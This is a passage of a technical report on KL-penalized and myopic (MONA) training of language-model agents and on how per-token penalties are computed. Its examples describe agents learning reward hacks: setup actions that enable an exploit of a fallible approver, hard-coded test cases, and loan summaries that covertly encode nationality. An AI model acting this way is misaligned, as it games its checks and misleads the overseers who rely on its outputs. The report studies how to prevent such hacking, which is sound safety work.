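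Under myopic training, the two possible first actions have equal approval, so the probability of the setup action stays at 10 percent. If the agent takes it, the weights at the second step are $0.2\,e^5 \approx 29.7$ for the exploit and $0.8\,e \approx 2.2$ for everything else, so the agent takes the exploit 93 percent of the time.

To find the whole-episode posterior, we weight each kind of episode, leaving out the first approval because it is the same in all of them. The setup action followed by the exploit has weight $0.02\,e^5 \approx 2.97$. The setup action followed by an honest report has weight $0.08\,e \approx 0.22$, and episodes that start from the raw records have weight $0.9\,e \approx 2.45$. The setup action's share of the total weight is therefore $3.19/5.63$, or about 57 percent.

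| Episode | Reference policy | Per-action posterior | Whole-episode posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup action, then exploit | 2% | 9.3% | 52.7% |
| Setup action, then honest report | 8% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Raw records, then any report | 90% | 90% | 43.4% |

Myopic training still makes the exploit more than four times as common as before, because the exploit is a single action that fools the approver. But while the first two approvals are tied, myopic training can't raise the exploit's probability above 10 percent at any value of $\beta$. Full-horizon training has no such ceiling, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it already raises the probability of the setup action to 98.5 percent.

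The ceiling depends on the tied approvals and on how often the reference policy already takes the setup action. If the approver gave the spreadsheet 1 point more than the raw records, myopic training would raise the rate of the setup action to 23 percent. With tied approvals, myopic training neither encourages nor discourages the setup action, so if the reference policy already opened the spreadsheet 80 percent of the time, the trained agent would too, and about three episodes in four would end in the exploit.

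### The soft Bellman recursion

An agent chooses one action at a time and can't pick an episode from a list. To find the policy that produces the 57 percent, we can work backwards from the last action. The method comes from *control as inference*, which treats the choice of actions as a problem in probability, asking which actions were likely given that every step turned out well. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the theory for an agent that maximizes reward plus entropy, a measure of how random its policy is. The derivation starts from a uniform prior over actions, but this loses no generality because any other prior can go into the reward. With $r/\beta + \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reward, Levine's objective becomes the KL-penalized total approval, divided by $\beta$:

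$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(r(s_i,a_i) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}\right)\right].$$

Nothing follows the last action, so the optimum for one situation applies there, and the best attainable score is $\beta\log Z(s_T)$. Call this score $V(s_T)$. One step earlier, an action is worth its own approval plus the $V$ of the situation it leads to. The agent therefore faces the same one-situation problem again, with this larger quantity, $Q$, in place of approval. Repeating the argument gives, for every step,

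$$Q(s_i,a_i) = r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{i+1})\right],$$

$$V(s_i) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_i)\,e^{Q(s_i,a)/\beta},$$

$$\pi(a \mid s_i) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_i)\,e^{(Q(s_i,a)-V(s_i))/\beta},$$

where $V$ is zero after the last action. These equations form the *soft Bellman recursion*. The ordinary Bellman recursion of reinforcement learning gives a situation the value of its best action. Here $V$ approaches that maximum as $\beta$ shrinks, and it approaches the reference policy's average as $\beta$ grows. Myopic training drops the term $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{i+1})]$ and keeps everything else.

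In the example, $V$ is $\log 31.9 \approx 3.46$ after the setup action and 1 after the raw records. The odds of the setup action are then $0.1\,e^{3.46}$ to $0.9\,e^{1}$, which again gives 57 percent. The value 3.46 is also the agent's average approval at the second step, 4.73, minus the penalty for its KL divergence of 1.27 nats from the reference policy.

The recursion matches the whole-episode posterior exactly only if the environment responds predictably. Bayes' rule, applied to a whole episode, updates the environment's random responses along with the agent's actions, as though the agent could make good luck more likely. Its version of the first equation is

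$$Q(s_i,a_i) = r(s_i,a_i) + \beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(s_{i+1})/\beta}\right].$$

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a situation worth 10 and otherwise leads to one worth nothing. At $\beta = 1$ this version values the gamble at 5.4, far above a guaranteed 1, although the gamble's average value is 0.1. Levine points out that this makes an agent seek risk. Holding the environment's probabilities fixed and updating only the policy corrects this, and gives the recursion with the ordinary average. For an agent that deals with unpredictable web pages or users, the target of KL-penalized training is therefore the closest match to the whole-episode posterior that changing the policy alone can achieve.

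### Later KL charges as an incentive

Myopic training has to exclude later KL penalties as well as later approval. An earlier action can influence the situation the agent faces later, and the later penalty depends on that situation. These penalties are easy to overlook because they are meant to restrain the agent.

In Levine's formula for the training update, penalties at later steps affect earlier actions. The formula changes the probability of each action according to a sum over that action and all later ones, and each term contains a reward minus the log-probability of the action taken. With a reference policy, the log-ratio used in the KL penalty replaces the log-probability. A programmer can implement this by subtracting the penalty from the reward at each step of an ordinary training algorithm and leaving the rest unchanged. The algorithm then treats future penalties as it treats future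 rewards, and reinforces actions that avoid them.

Suppose a developer in the spreadsheet example excludes later approval from each action's update but includes later KL penalties. After the setup action, the agent will take the exploit 93 percent of the time and incur a KL penalty of 1.27 nats. After the raw records, every report gets the same approval, so the agent has no reason to depart from the reference policy and incurs no penalty. This difference in penalties lowers the setup action's probability from 10 to 3 percent.

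That apparent benefit comes from how this example is arranged. Suppose instead that two equally common first actions both lead to a chance to use the exploit. The reference policy takes the exploit 20 percent of the time after one of them and 50 percent after the other. The trained agent will nearly always take it, with a penalty of 1.27 nats in the first situation and 0.60 in the second. If later penalties count towards the update on the first action, the agent learns to favour the action that leads to the second situation, choosing it 66 percent of the time instead of 50, because the penalty is smaller where the reference policy already uses the exploit more often.

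KL penalties are generally low where the agent has little to gain by departing from the reference policy, or where the reference policy already does what the approver rewards. Neither condition shows whether a situation is safe. Counting later penalties towards the present action also undermines the control-incentive theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, which relies on later rewards not counting towards that action. The action can then affect something the agent is trained to maximize by changing later situations.

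### What to cut at the end of an action

To keep a KL penalty myopic, a developer has to assign each action its own penalty before splitting the episode into single-action sub-episodes. If the developer instead subtracts the episode's total penalty from every action's approval, or updates every action using one score for the whole episode, penalties for later actions affect the updates to earlier ones.

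Many algorithms also train a second network to estimate future reward, and use its estimate in place of rewards beyond the recorded data. This estimate has to be zero at the end of each action. Otherwise, approval and KL penalties from later actions still affect the update through the estimate, even after the developer has removed them from the data. Methods that combine estimates from several successive steps also have to stop at the end of the action.

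The return for each token should run to the end of its action and no further. The approver scores a complete message or program, so the return for an early token must include the approval that arrives at the end and the KL penalties on later tokens in the same action. Myopic optimization is equivalent to a discount factor $\gamma$ of zero when each step is a whole action. In code that treats each token as a step, setting $\gamma$ to zero would train only the last token on the approval.

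A KL penalty can also be added directly to the training loss, as a separate term for each situation in the data. The gradient of that term treats the situation as fixed, so earlier actions get no credit or blame for the penalty in situations they led to. However, this method treats tokens within an action differently than a penalty in the reward does.

### Approval can bring the foresight back

Even with every cut in place, the approver's score can include a forecast. In MONA's terms, the non-myopic approval $r^A$ replaces $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{i+1})]$, the expected value of the next state, in the recursion, so the trained policy depends on whose future actions the forecast assumes. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if $r^A$ is the value of continuing with the optimal policy for the training reward, an unpenalized MONA agent also becomes optimal for that reward. They present this as evidence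 that myopic training need not sacrifice performance. It also means a perfect forecast of a flawed reward would teach the agent the same multi-step exploits as ordinary training.

In the loan task, the agent learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary even when a frozen policy finished the episode to provide the forecasts. This setup seems cautious because the agent no longer controls the later actions and so can't coordinate with its future self. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that an applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality matched it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one $-1$, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

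The experiment compared two sources of approval for the summary: a language model's rating and the result of the frozen policy's decision. To test whether nationality mattered, only the nationality in each application was changed. This had little effect on the MONA agent's performance when approval came from the language model's rating, but nationality affected the decisions when approval came from the frozen policy's result. The frozen policy rejected the loan when the summary was gloomy, without being trained to do so.

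Ordinary training produced the same kind of code, which can be subtle. In one example, the applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was Welsh, but when only her nationality was changed to English, it wrote that her expenses left very little disposable income.

Farquhar and colleagues also gave summaries from ordinary training to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the trained agent's own. Early in training the frozen model did almost as well, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any reader would respond. Later the trained agent did better, because it had learned to read in its second step a code it wrote in its first. This suggests that approval from a frozen policy would reinforce the early exploit but give no extra credit for a code that only the trained agent can read.

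The spreadsheet example has the same structure. Rolling out the reference policy after the setup action gives an average approval of $0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.8$, compared with 1 after the raw records. Adding these forecasts to the first approvals changes the setup action's share to

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{1.8}}{0.1\,e^{1.8}+0.9\,e^{1}} \approx 0.20.$$

Basing approval on rollouts from the reference policy doubles the setup action's share, from 10 to about 20 percent, even though the optimizer doesn't credit the action with any later reward. Full-horizon training raises the share further, to 57 percent. The effect is smaller with reference rollouts because the reference policy completes the exploit only one time in five. If the developer instead ran the rollouts with the newly trained agent, whose average approval after the setup action is 4.73, the share would rise to 82 percent. This is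 higher than under full-horizon training because the rollouts include the later approval but not the later KL penalties.

Forecasts based on judgement can also be unsafe. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways to construct approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help. A less restrictive method, which they used in their main experiments, is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. They also consider a prediction market. In the loan task, a trader might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the reward would be undeserved. The overseer would then approve the exploit without running the episode. Predicting the agent's future score more accurately can therefore make the approval worse, so a forecast should instead predict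 how much the action helps with the real task.

### Horizons between one action and the whole episode

Developers can also credit each action with the rewards from the next few steps and use a forecast for anything later. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the Camera Dropbox gridworld. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The developers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can get the reward twice. With a good forecast, an agent that optimized only one step ahead pushed in a single box, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. With a poor forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. If developers add a KL penalty, it has to stop at the same horizon as the reward, because penalties on later actions would make the agent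 plan further ahead than they intended.

In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the habit in about as many training steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. It could do so because the approval came from the value of a policy that pushes in one box, and each unnecessary step lowered that value by 0.01. A KL penalty toward the starting policy would have discouraged this unlearning. Where blocking the camera adds only a step or two, a $\beta$ well above 0.01 would leave much of the habit in place. The reference policy therefore has to be free of such setup habits, or the approver has to mark them down by much more than $\beta$.

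### Sampling from the whole-episode posterior

*Agentic Monte Carlo* approximates the whole-episode posterior without training the agent. It is for proprietary models that developers can use but not modify. It runs many episodes in parallel with the unmodified model, which serves as the prior. At chosen steps, it weights each unfinished episode by its reward so far and its predicted future reward. It then resamples the episodes according to these weights, which duplicates promising ones and drops weak ones. As the number of episodes grows, the weighted set approaches the posterior.

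The correct forecast for these weights is a soft value, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta}]$, where $R$ is the remaining reward when the unmodified model continues. Estimating it would take many continuations from every situation, so the researchers train a smaller language model to predict the ordinary remaining reward from single episodes. In the spreadsheet example, this changes the forecast after the setup action from 3.46 to 1.8. With enough episodes, later reweighting corrects for the substitution and the target stays the same, but the substitution does matter when there are few episodes.

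The method also treats the environment's responses as part of the model's behaviour, so its target is an optimistic posterior that gives more weight to lucky responses. This is reasonable in a simulated shop, where one can run fifteen copies and keep the lucky one, but an agent that acts once in the real world can't do that.

In the experiments, the researchers kept the highest-scoring of fifteen episodes. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the open model Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.16 with one attempt, 0.56 with the best of fifteen independent attempts, and 0.63 with the new method. On TextCraft, a crafting game, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored lower with the method (0.79) than with fifteen independent attempts (0.89). *Agentic Monte Carlo* suggests that GPT-5.1's episodes were too alike for the forecast to separate good from bad, so the method discarded some promising ones. All these scores come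 from the benchmarks' own rewards, so the experiments test how well the search finds reward and don't cover an approver who can be fooled.

With such an approver, the search would also find setup actions. If we run fifteen reference episodes in the spreadsheet example and keep the one with the highest approval, that episode contains the exploit about 26 percent of the time. Resampling once after the first action raises this to about 39 percent with ordinary forecasts and 66 percent with soft values. Running this search on a MONA-trained agent would bring back a preference for setup actions that its training had avoided.

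When single actions are filtered by their own approval, the resulting samples come from the per-action posterior, because each candidate is compared only with alternatives in the same situation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* compares episodes that are in different situations, and an early action can be selected because of where it led.

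## Penalties counted per token and per action

So far, this report has treated the penalty as one number for a complete action. Training code usually computes it token by token, because a language model gives probabilities for the next token and not for a whole message. The two penalties are the same when counted correctly. Common implementations count incorrectly in several ways, so $\beta$ no longer sets the penalty per nat that the developers intended.

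### From tokens to actions

Write an action as a string of tokens, $a = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$, where the last token ends the action. The action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies turns this product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s, y_{<t})}.$$

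Averaging both sides over the trained policy's actions gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_t\right],$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities after $y_{<t}$. An action's divergence is thus the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. The average covers only the openings that the trained policy actually writes, so a large change after an opening it never uses adds nothing.

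Suppose the first token of a program begins either a general solution or a long if-else statement. The reference policy begins a general solution 90 percent of the time, and every general solution earns an approval of 0.8. After beginning an if-else statement, the reference policy covers every test case 20 percent of the time, which earns 1.0. The other 80 percent of the time, it misses some test cases and earns 0.6. To keep the arithmetic short, everything after the first token counts as a second token.

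At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy opens the if-else statement 15 percent of the time. When it does, it goes on to cover every test case 93 percent of the time. The first token contributes 0.012 nats. The second contributes 1.27 nats if the policy has opened the if-else statement and nothing otherwise. The action's divergence is $0.012 + 0.15 \times 1.27 \approx 0.20$ nats, which matches the result of a direct calculation over the three kinds of program.

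### Penalties on later tokens

A per-token penalty subtracts $\beta$ times each token's log-ratio from the reward at that token, and the approval arrives after the last token. The token penalties are equivalent to a single penalty on the action if the developer sums them without averaging or discounting, and if each token's update includes the penalties on all later tokens of the same action. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, they are no longer equivalent, because a penalty 200 tokens later would count at 13 percent of its size.

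Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the correct update. The *gradient*, written $\nabla$, is the direction in which a change to the network's parameters raises a quantity fastest. For the divergence of one action, averaged over samples, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{u=t}^{L}\log\frac{\pi(y_u \mid s,y_{<u})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u \mid s,y_{<u})}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid s,y_{<t}).$$

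The inner sum starts at the current token because a token can't affect the penalties on earlier tokens. It stops at the end of the action because a myopic penalty must not include later actions.

Many implementations compute a separate penalty for each token and differentiate it on its own, leaving out the token's effect on later penalties. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient. In the programming example it changes where training settles:

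| | Reference policy | Later penalties included | Own penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an if-else statement | 10% | 15% | 38% |
| Hard-codes every test case | 2% | 14% | 36% |
| Expected approval | 0.788 | 0.826 | 0.866 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Approval minus penalty | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.789 |

The partial gradient credits the opening token with the approval that hard-coding will earn but omits the 1.27 nats of divergence that hard-coding requires. The agent hard-codes more than twice as often and scores barely better than the reference policy on the developers' objective.

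### Averages that make long actions cheap

Suppose an action of 20 tokens has a total divergence of 2 nats, or 0.1 nats per token. If the agent adds 180 tokens of filler that the reference policy would also have written, the total is still 2 nats, but the average falls to 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the developer subtracts $\beta$ times the total from the approval, the penalty is 0.2 for both actions. If the developer subtracts $\beta$ times the average, the penalty is 0.01 for the short action and 0.001 for the padded one. Averaging over $L$ tokens is the same as using a coefficient of $\beta/L$ on the total, so the agent can lower its penalty by writing more.

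Padding can increase the total KL divergence because the reference policy may have been about to stop. If it would have continued only 1 percent of the time, continuing every time adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. The summed penalty then rises from 0.2 to 0.66, so padding is not worthwhile under that penalty. But the average is $6.6/200 = 0.033$ nats per token, still only a third of the short action's average.

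Averaging does less damage when it applies to the approval as well as the penalty. The standard objective in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each output against others for the same prompt, adds up a reward term and a penalty at every token, then divides by the output's length. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to train a Minecraft agent on single actions. Both terms shrink together, so 2 nats still offset 0.2 of approval. But each token in an action ten times as long has a tenth of the weight, so a long bad action gets a weaker correction at each token than a short one. In a later stage of training, He and colleagues subtract a small amount for every token the agent produces, which directly discourages padding.

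Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch avoids this problem, because every token gets the same weight and the division only rescales the whole update. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses this form, which gives longer episodes more weight, for agents that call tools. Compared with weighting episodes equally, it turned the overall credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6 percent of batches. The agents get one reward for a whole episode, so every tool call in a failed episode counts as bad, including calls that worked. Failed episodes also tend to be longer, because the agent retries after errors, so they get more weight. Approval of single actions would remove much of the cause, because a successful call could earn a good score even in an episode that later failed.

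### Limits on each token

Instead of a price, a developer could set a maximum divergence for each token. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the conversion between the two scales. If no token's divergence exceeds $\delta$, including the decision to stop, and no action exceeds $L_{\max}$ tokens, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{action}) \le L_{\max}\,\delta.$$

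The paper applies the bound to successive versions of a policy during training, but it also holds for a trained policy and its reference, by the chain rule.

The MONA programming task has a limit of 4,096 tokens, so a cap of 0.01 nats per token allows up to 41 nats per action. Guaranteeing at most 2 nats per action requires a cap of about 0.0005 nats per token. At a token where the reference policy opens a hard-coded solution 10 percent of the time, that cap would let the trained policy go only to about 11 percent. Going to 50 percent would use 0.51 nats, well within the 2-nat limit for the action. A per-token cap therefore has to be far too loose for long actions or far too tight for single decisions. A penalty summed over the action avoids this problem because the agent can diverge from the reference policy wherever that gains the most approval, but this includes diverging at one decisive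 token that begins an exploit.

Some evidence suggests that the whole action is also a better unit for limiting updates. Ren and colleagues compared two versions of their training method, one that clips changes in the probability of a complete action and one that clips changes at each token. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.1 percent of questions correctly with per-action clipping and 45.7 percent with per-token clipping, which also scored lower on every other measure. The training curves come from one run per method and model size, so the smaller differences may be noise. The clipping is relative to the previous policy, so the result is not direct evidence about a penalty toward a fixed reference.

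### Two estimators of the same divergence

Developers usually estimate the divergence by the log-ratio at the tokens the agent happened to write, an estimator known as K1. Another, K3, adds a correction that averages to zero over the trained policy's tokens:

$$\text{K1} = \log w, \qquad \text{K3} = \log w + \frac{1}{w} - 1, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the earlier case, the reference policy hard-codes 10 percent of the time and the trained policy 50 percent. If a single token determines whether a solution is hard-coded, K1 is $-0.59$ for an honest solution and 1.61 for a hard-coded one, while K3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51 nats, the true divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it.

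A good estimate of the divergence need not give a good penalty, because training uses the gradient and the gradient depends on where the estimate goes. A developer can subtract it from the reward. The algorithm then treats it as a fixed number and lowers the probability of tokens with large estimates. Or the developer can add it to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes by differentiation, in which case the gradient reflects how the estimate changes with the parameters while the sampled tokens stay the same. The true gradient has both parts:

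$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k(y)]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}},$$

where $k$ is either estimator.

For K1, $\nabla k$ is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. K1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient, and K1 in the loss gives no penalty on average, only noise. For K3, the loss part is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with the two policies swapped. The reward part is the gradient of the intended divergence minus that of the swapped one.

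*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations on language models. The table shows the results beside the hard-coding example. Its middle columns give the slope of each penalty, which is how strongly the penalty resists a small rise in the probability of hard-coding when that probability is 50 or 90 percent.

| Estimator and place | Slope at 50% | Slope at 90% | Training in Shah and colleagues |
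|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | 4.39 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.60 | −4.49 | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 1.60 | 8.89 | Stable |

The negative slope means that K3 in the reward pushes the agent further from the reference policy. When the agent hard-codes 90 percent of the time, honest solutions are much rarer than under the reference policy, and K3 is 5.8 for an honest solution and 1.3 for a hard-coded one. Subtracting K3 from the reward therefore discourages the honest solution more. In this example, the direction of the push reverses when hard-coding reaches about 73 percent. K1 is $-2.2$ for the honest solution at the same 90 percent rate, so subtracting it raises the reward for returning to the reference policy's behaviour.

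### What the language-model experiments found

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. A program checked the final answers. Training with K3 in the reward partially or completely collapsed at every value of $\beta$. Training with K1 in the loss was unstable at some values, and the researchers suspect that the added noise was the cause. Where it was stable, the model did about as well as with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient.

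K1 in the reward also outperformed K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's average scores were 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16 percent higher on mathematics and 4 percent higher on the sciences. Shah and colleagues measured how far each trained model moved from its starting point and how random its outputs were, but neither measure explained the difference.

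When a training system updates the model while older copies of it are still generating answers, none of the four combinations gives an exact gradient. In experiments with this setup, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss at $\beta = 0.005$.

Tang and Munos compared the correct gradient with K3 in the loss in two experiments on Llama models. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics at $\beta = 0.001$, and the two methods produced similar curves of reward against divergence from the reference policy. They attribute this to the divergence and its swapped version being nearly equal while the policies are close. In the second, they trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model whose policy was initially far from its own. K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence. The correct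 gradient for each token reduced it, and a gradient that also included later tokens reduced it faster.

Tang and Munos compare rewards at equal divergence, while Shah and colleagues compare test scores at equal $\beta$, so their differing results on whether the choice of penalty matters close to the reference policy do not necessarily conflict. Two penalties could offer the same trade-off between reward and divergence, yet training at the same $\beta$ could end at different points along it. Both papers also use checked answers, so neither measures how well a penalty restrains an agent that has found a way to fool its approver.

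### A different penalty under the same name

For a safeguard against exploits, K3 in the loss may be the most worrying combination, because nothing visibly goes wrong. Training is stable and the recorded estimate is an accurate one, but the agent is heading for a different optimum. Tang and Munos give its form when the penalty is the swapped divergence:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\lambda - r(s,a)},$$

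where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the agent chooses between a sound, a misleading and a poor action, with approvals of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, and the choice comes down to one token. If the reference policy takes the misleading action once in 50 attempts and $\beta = 0.1$, the agent takes it 36 percent of the time under the intended penalty and 73 percent under the swapped one. If the reference policy takes it only once in 10,000 attempts, the rates are 0.3 percent and 72 percent.

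The swapped divergence averages over the reference policy's actions, so it penalizes the agent for taking that policy's usual actions less often and depends little on what the agent does instead. Moving half of all probability to a new action adds about 0.69 nats to the penalty, however rare that action was before. With K3 in the loss, an exploit's rarity under the reference policy therefore gives almost no protection once the agent has found it. Rarity still makes the exploit harder to find, which may be why the difference doesn't show up in short runs.

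Tang and Munos regard the swapped penalty as an accidental effect of the estimator. If a developer multiplies K3's correction term by any constant, the estimate of the divergence stays unbiased, but the penalty in the loss is scaled by that constant and disappears if the constant is zero. They note that other researchers treat the swapped penalty as a legitimate design.

Developers can get the intended gradient in several ways. They can put K1 in the reward, and Shah and colleagues list the settings for this in three common training libraries. They can also add either estimator to both the reward and the loss, which works at least when the training data comes from the agent's current policy. K2, which is half the squared log-ratio, is a biased estimate of the divergence but has the right gradient in the loss. However, it leaves out later penalties when applied token by token.

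A developer can also check the penalty's effect by adding up K1 over each complete action and tracking the average over many actions. The average per token is easier to read on a chart, but it can make a large total look small. For example, 0.001 nats per token adds up to about 4 nats over an action of 4,096 tokens.

### Reasoning, commands and text from the environment

An agent's record of an episode mixes text it wrote with text it received, such as web pages, error messages and users' replies. Only the agent's own tokens should count towards the penalty. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) defines a single divergence for an entire multi-turn episode, using the ratio of the episode's probabilities under the two policies. The environment's responses have the same probability under both policies, so they cancel, and the logarithm of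 the ratio is the sum of the log-ratios for the agent's own tokens.

If a programmer forgets to exclude the environment's text, the penalty also measures how differently the two models predict that text. The agent could then lower its penalty by choosing tools whose output both models predict alike, which has nothing to do with safety. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* excludes tool outputs from its objective. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, describe this exclusion as the usual way to extend single-answer training to several turns.

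Reasoning is harder to handle. Many agents write out their thoughts before a command, and the environment executes only the command. By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole action equals the divergence of the reasoning plus the expected divergence of the command given the reasoning. Suppose the reference policy's reasoning settles on hard-coding the tests 10 percent of the time, training raises this to 90 percent, and the code always follows the plan. The divergence of the whole action is then 1.76 nats, all of it from the reasoning. Both policies write the same code given the same plan, so a penalty on the command alone would be zero.

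A penalty on the reasoning alone fails in the opposite case, where the agent writes a harmless plan and then a command that doesn't follow from it. It would also teach the agent that departures from the reference policy go unpenalized if they don't appear in its reasoning, which could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

A developer might really want to penalize only the divergence between the two policies' commands, whatever reasoning came first. This divergence is never larger than that of the whole action, and penalizing it would ignore harmless changes in how the agent thinks. But computing it exactly is infeasible, because it requires the total probability of a command over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. Penalizing both the reasoning and the command is the safe substitute, and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* applies its KL term to all the tokens the agent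 generates.

A penalty summed over tokens also counts harmless changes of wording. A drift of 0.002 nats per token over 2,000 tokens of reasoning adds 4 nats, more than twice what the switch to hard-coding adds. A developer who sees a large total and lowers $\beta$ to let the reasoning vary more also reduces the penalty for the switch.

### Smaller penalties where the reference policy is unsure

Some tokens matter far more than others, and a penalty on those can keep an agent from learning. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this with GPT-2, a small language model. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to a fixed length, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add slightly longer numbers. Most of the steps it had learned still worked on the longer numbers. The model tended to fail at a few *critical tokens*,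 where it had to process the extra digit but was inclined to treat the number as if it were shorter. A mistake there always led to a wrong answer, and the model was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

Despite the title, their method keeps the penalty and reduces it where the original model was uncertain. They multiply each token's penalty by

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k},$$

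where $H$ is the entropy of the original model's next-token probabilities, $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy, and $k$ is an exponent that the developer chooses. A token at which the fraction is 0.87 keeps 87 percent of its penalty with $k = 1$ and 25 percent with $k = 10$.

The modified penalty clearly beat the ordinary one in a test on eight-digit addition, using a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits. Under the ordinary penalty, the model's probability of getting two critical tokens right often fell back to its starting value. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the model and the task are small, and that the method doesn't help where the original model is confidently wrong.

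The effect may also be weaker in a larger model. GPT-2 worked with single characters here, so $H_{\max}$ was small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the fraction is 0.97 when the reference policy splits 90 to 10 between two tokens, and even $k = 10$ leaves three quarters of the penalty in place.

When an agent is trained on approval, the tokens where the reference policy is uncertain include those where the agent chooses between an honest solution and an exploit. Reducing the KL penalty at uncertain tokens could only help GPT-2 with addition, because a correct answer to an addition problem is never an exploit. With a fallible approver, the same reduction makes it easier for the agent to switch to whatever the approver overrates. Weighting the tokens also breaks the chain rule, so the weighted sum no longer equals the KL divergence of the action, and the formula for the KL-regularized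 optimum no longer describes the policy that training approaches.

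## Choosing the coefficient and when to move the reference

A developer who computes the penalty correctly still has to decide how strong to make it. One way is to fix $\beta$, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, and accept whatever divergence results. Another is to fix a target divergence and adjust $\beta$ until the agent reaches it. For a fully trained agent in a single situation, the two methods can produce the same policy, but they respond differently when the scale of approval changes.

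### A price per nat and a budget of nats

With a budget of $\kappa$ nats, the developer wants the policy with the highest expected approval among all those whose divergence is at most $\kappa$. The *Lagrangian* turns this limit into a price $\lambda$ for exceeding it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(s,a)] - \lambda\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa\right).$$

Since $\lambda\kappa$ is the same for every policy, this is the penalized objective with $\beta = \lambda$, plus a constant. Suppose the KL-regularized optimum $\pi^*$ for some $\beta$ has a divergence of exactly $\kappa$. It has the highest penalized score, so every other policy $\pi$ satisfies

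$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\left(\kappa - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right).$$

If $\pi$ stays within the budget, the bracket is zero or positive, so $\pi$ can't earn more approval than $\pi^*$. Each $\beta$ therefore gives the best policy for one budget. Conversely, every budget that limits the agent has a matching $\beta$, because the optimum's divergence rises continuously as $\beta$ falls. At the optimum, $\beta$ is also the extra approval per nat that a slightly larger budget would allow.

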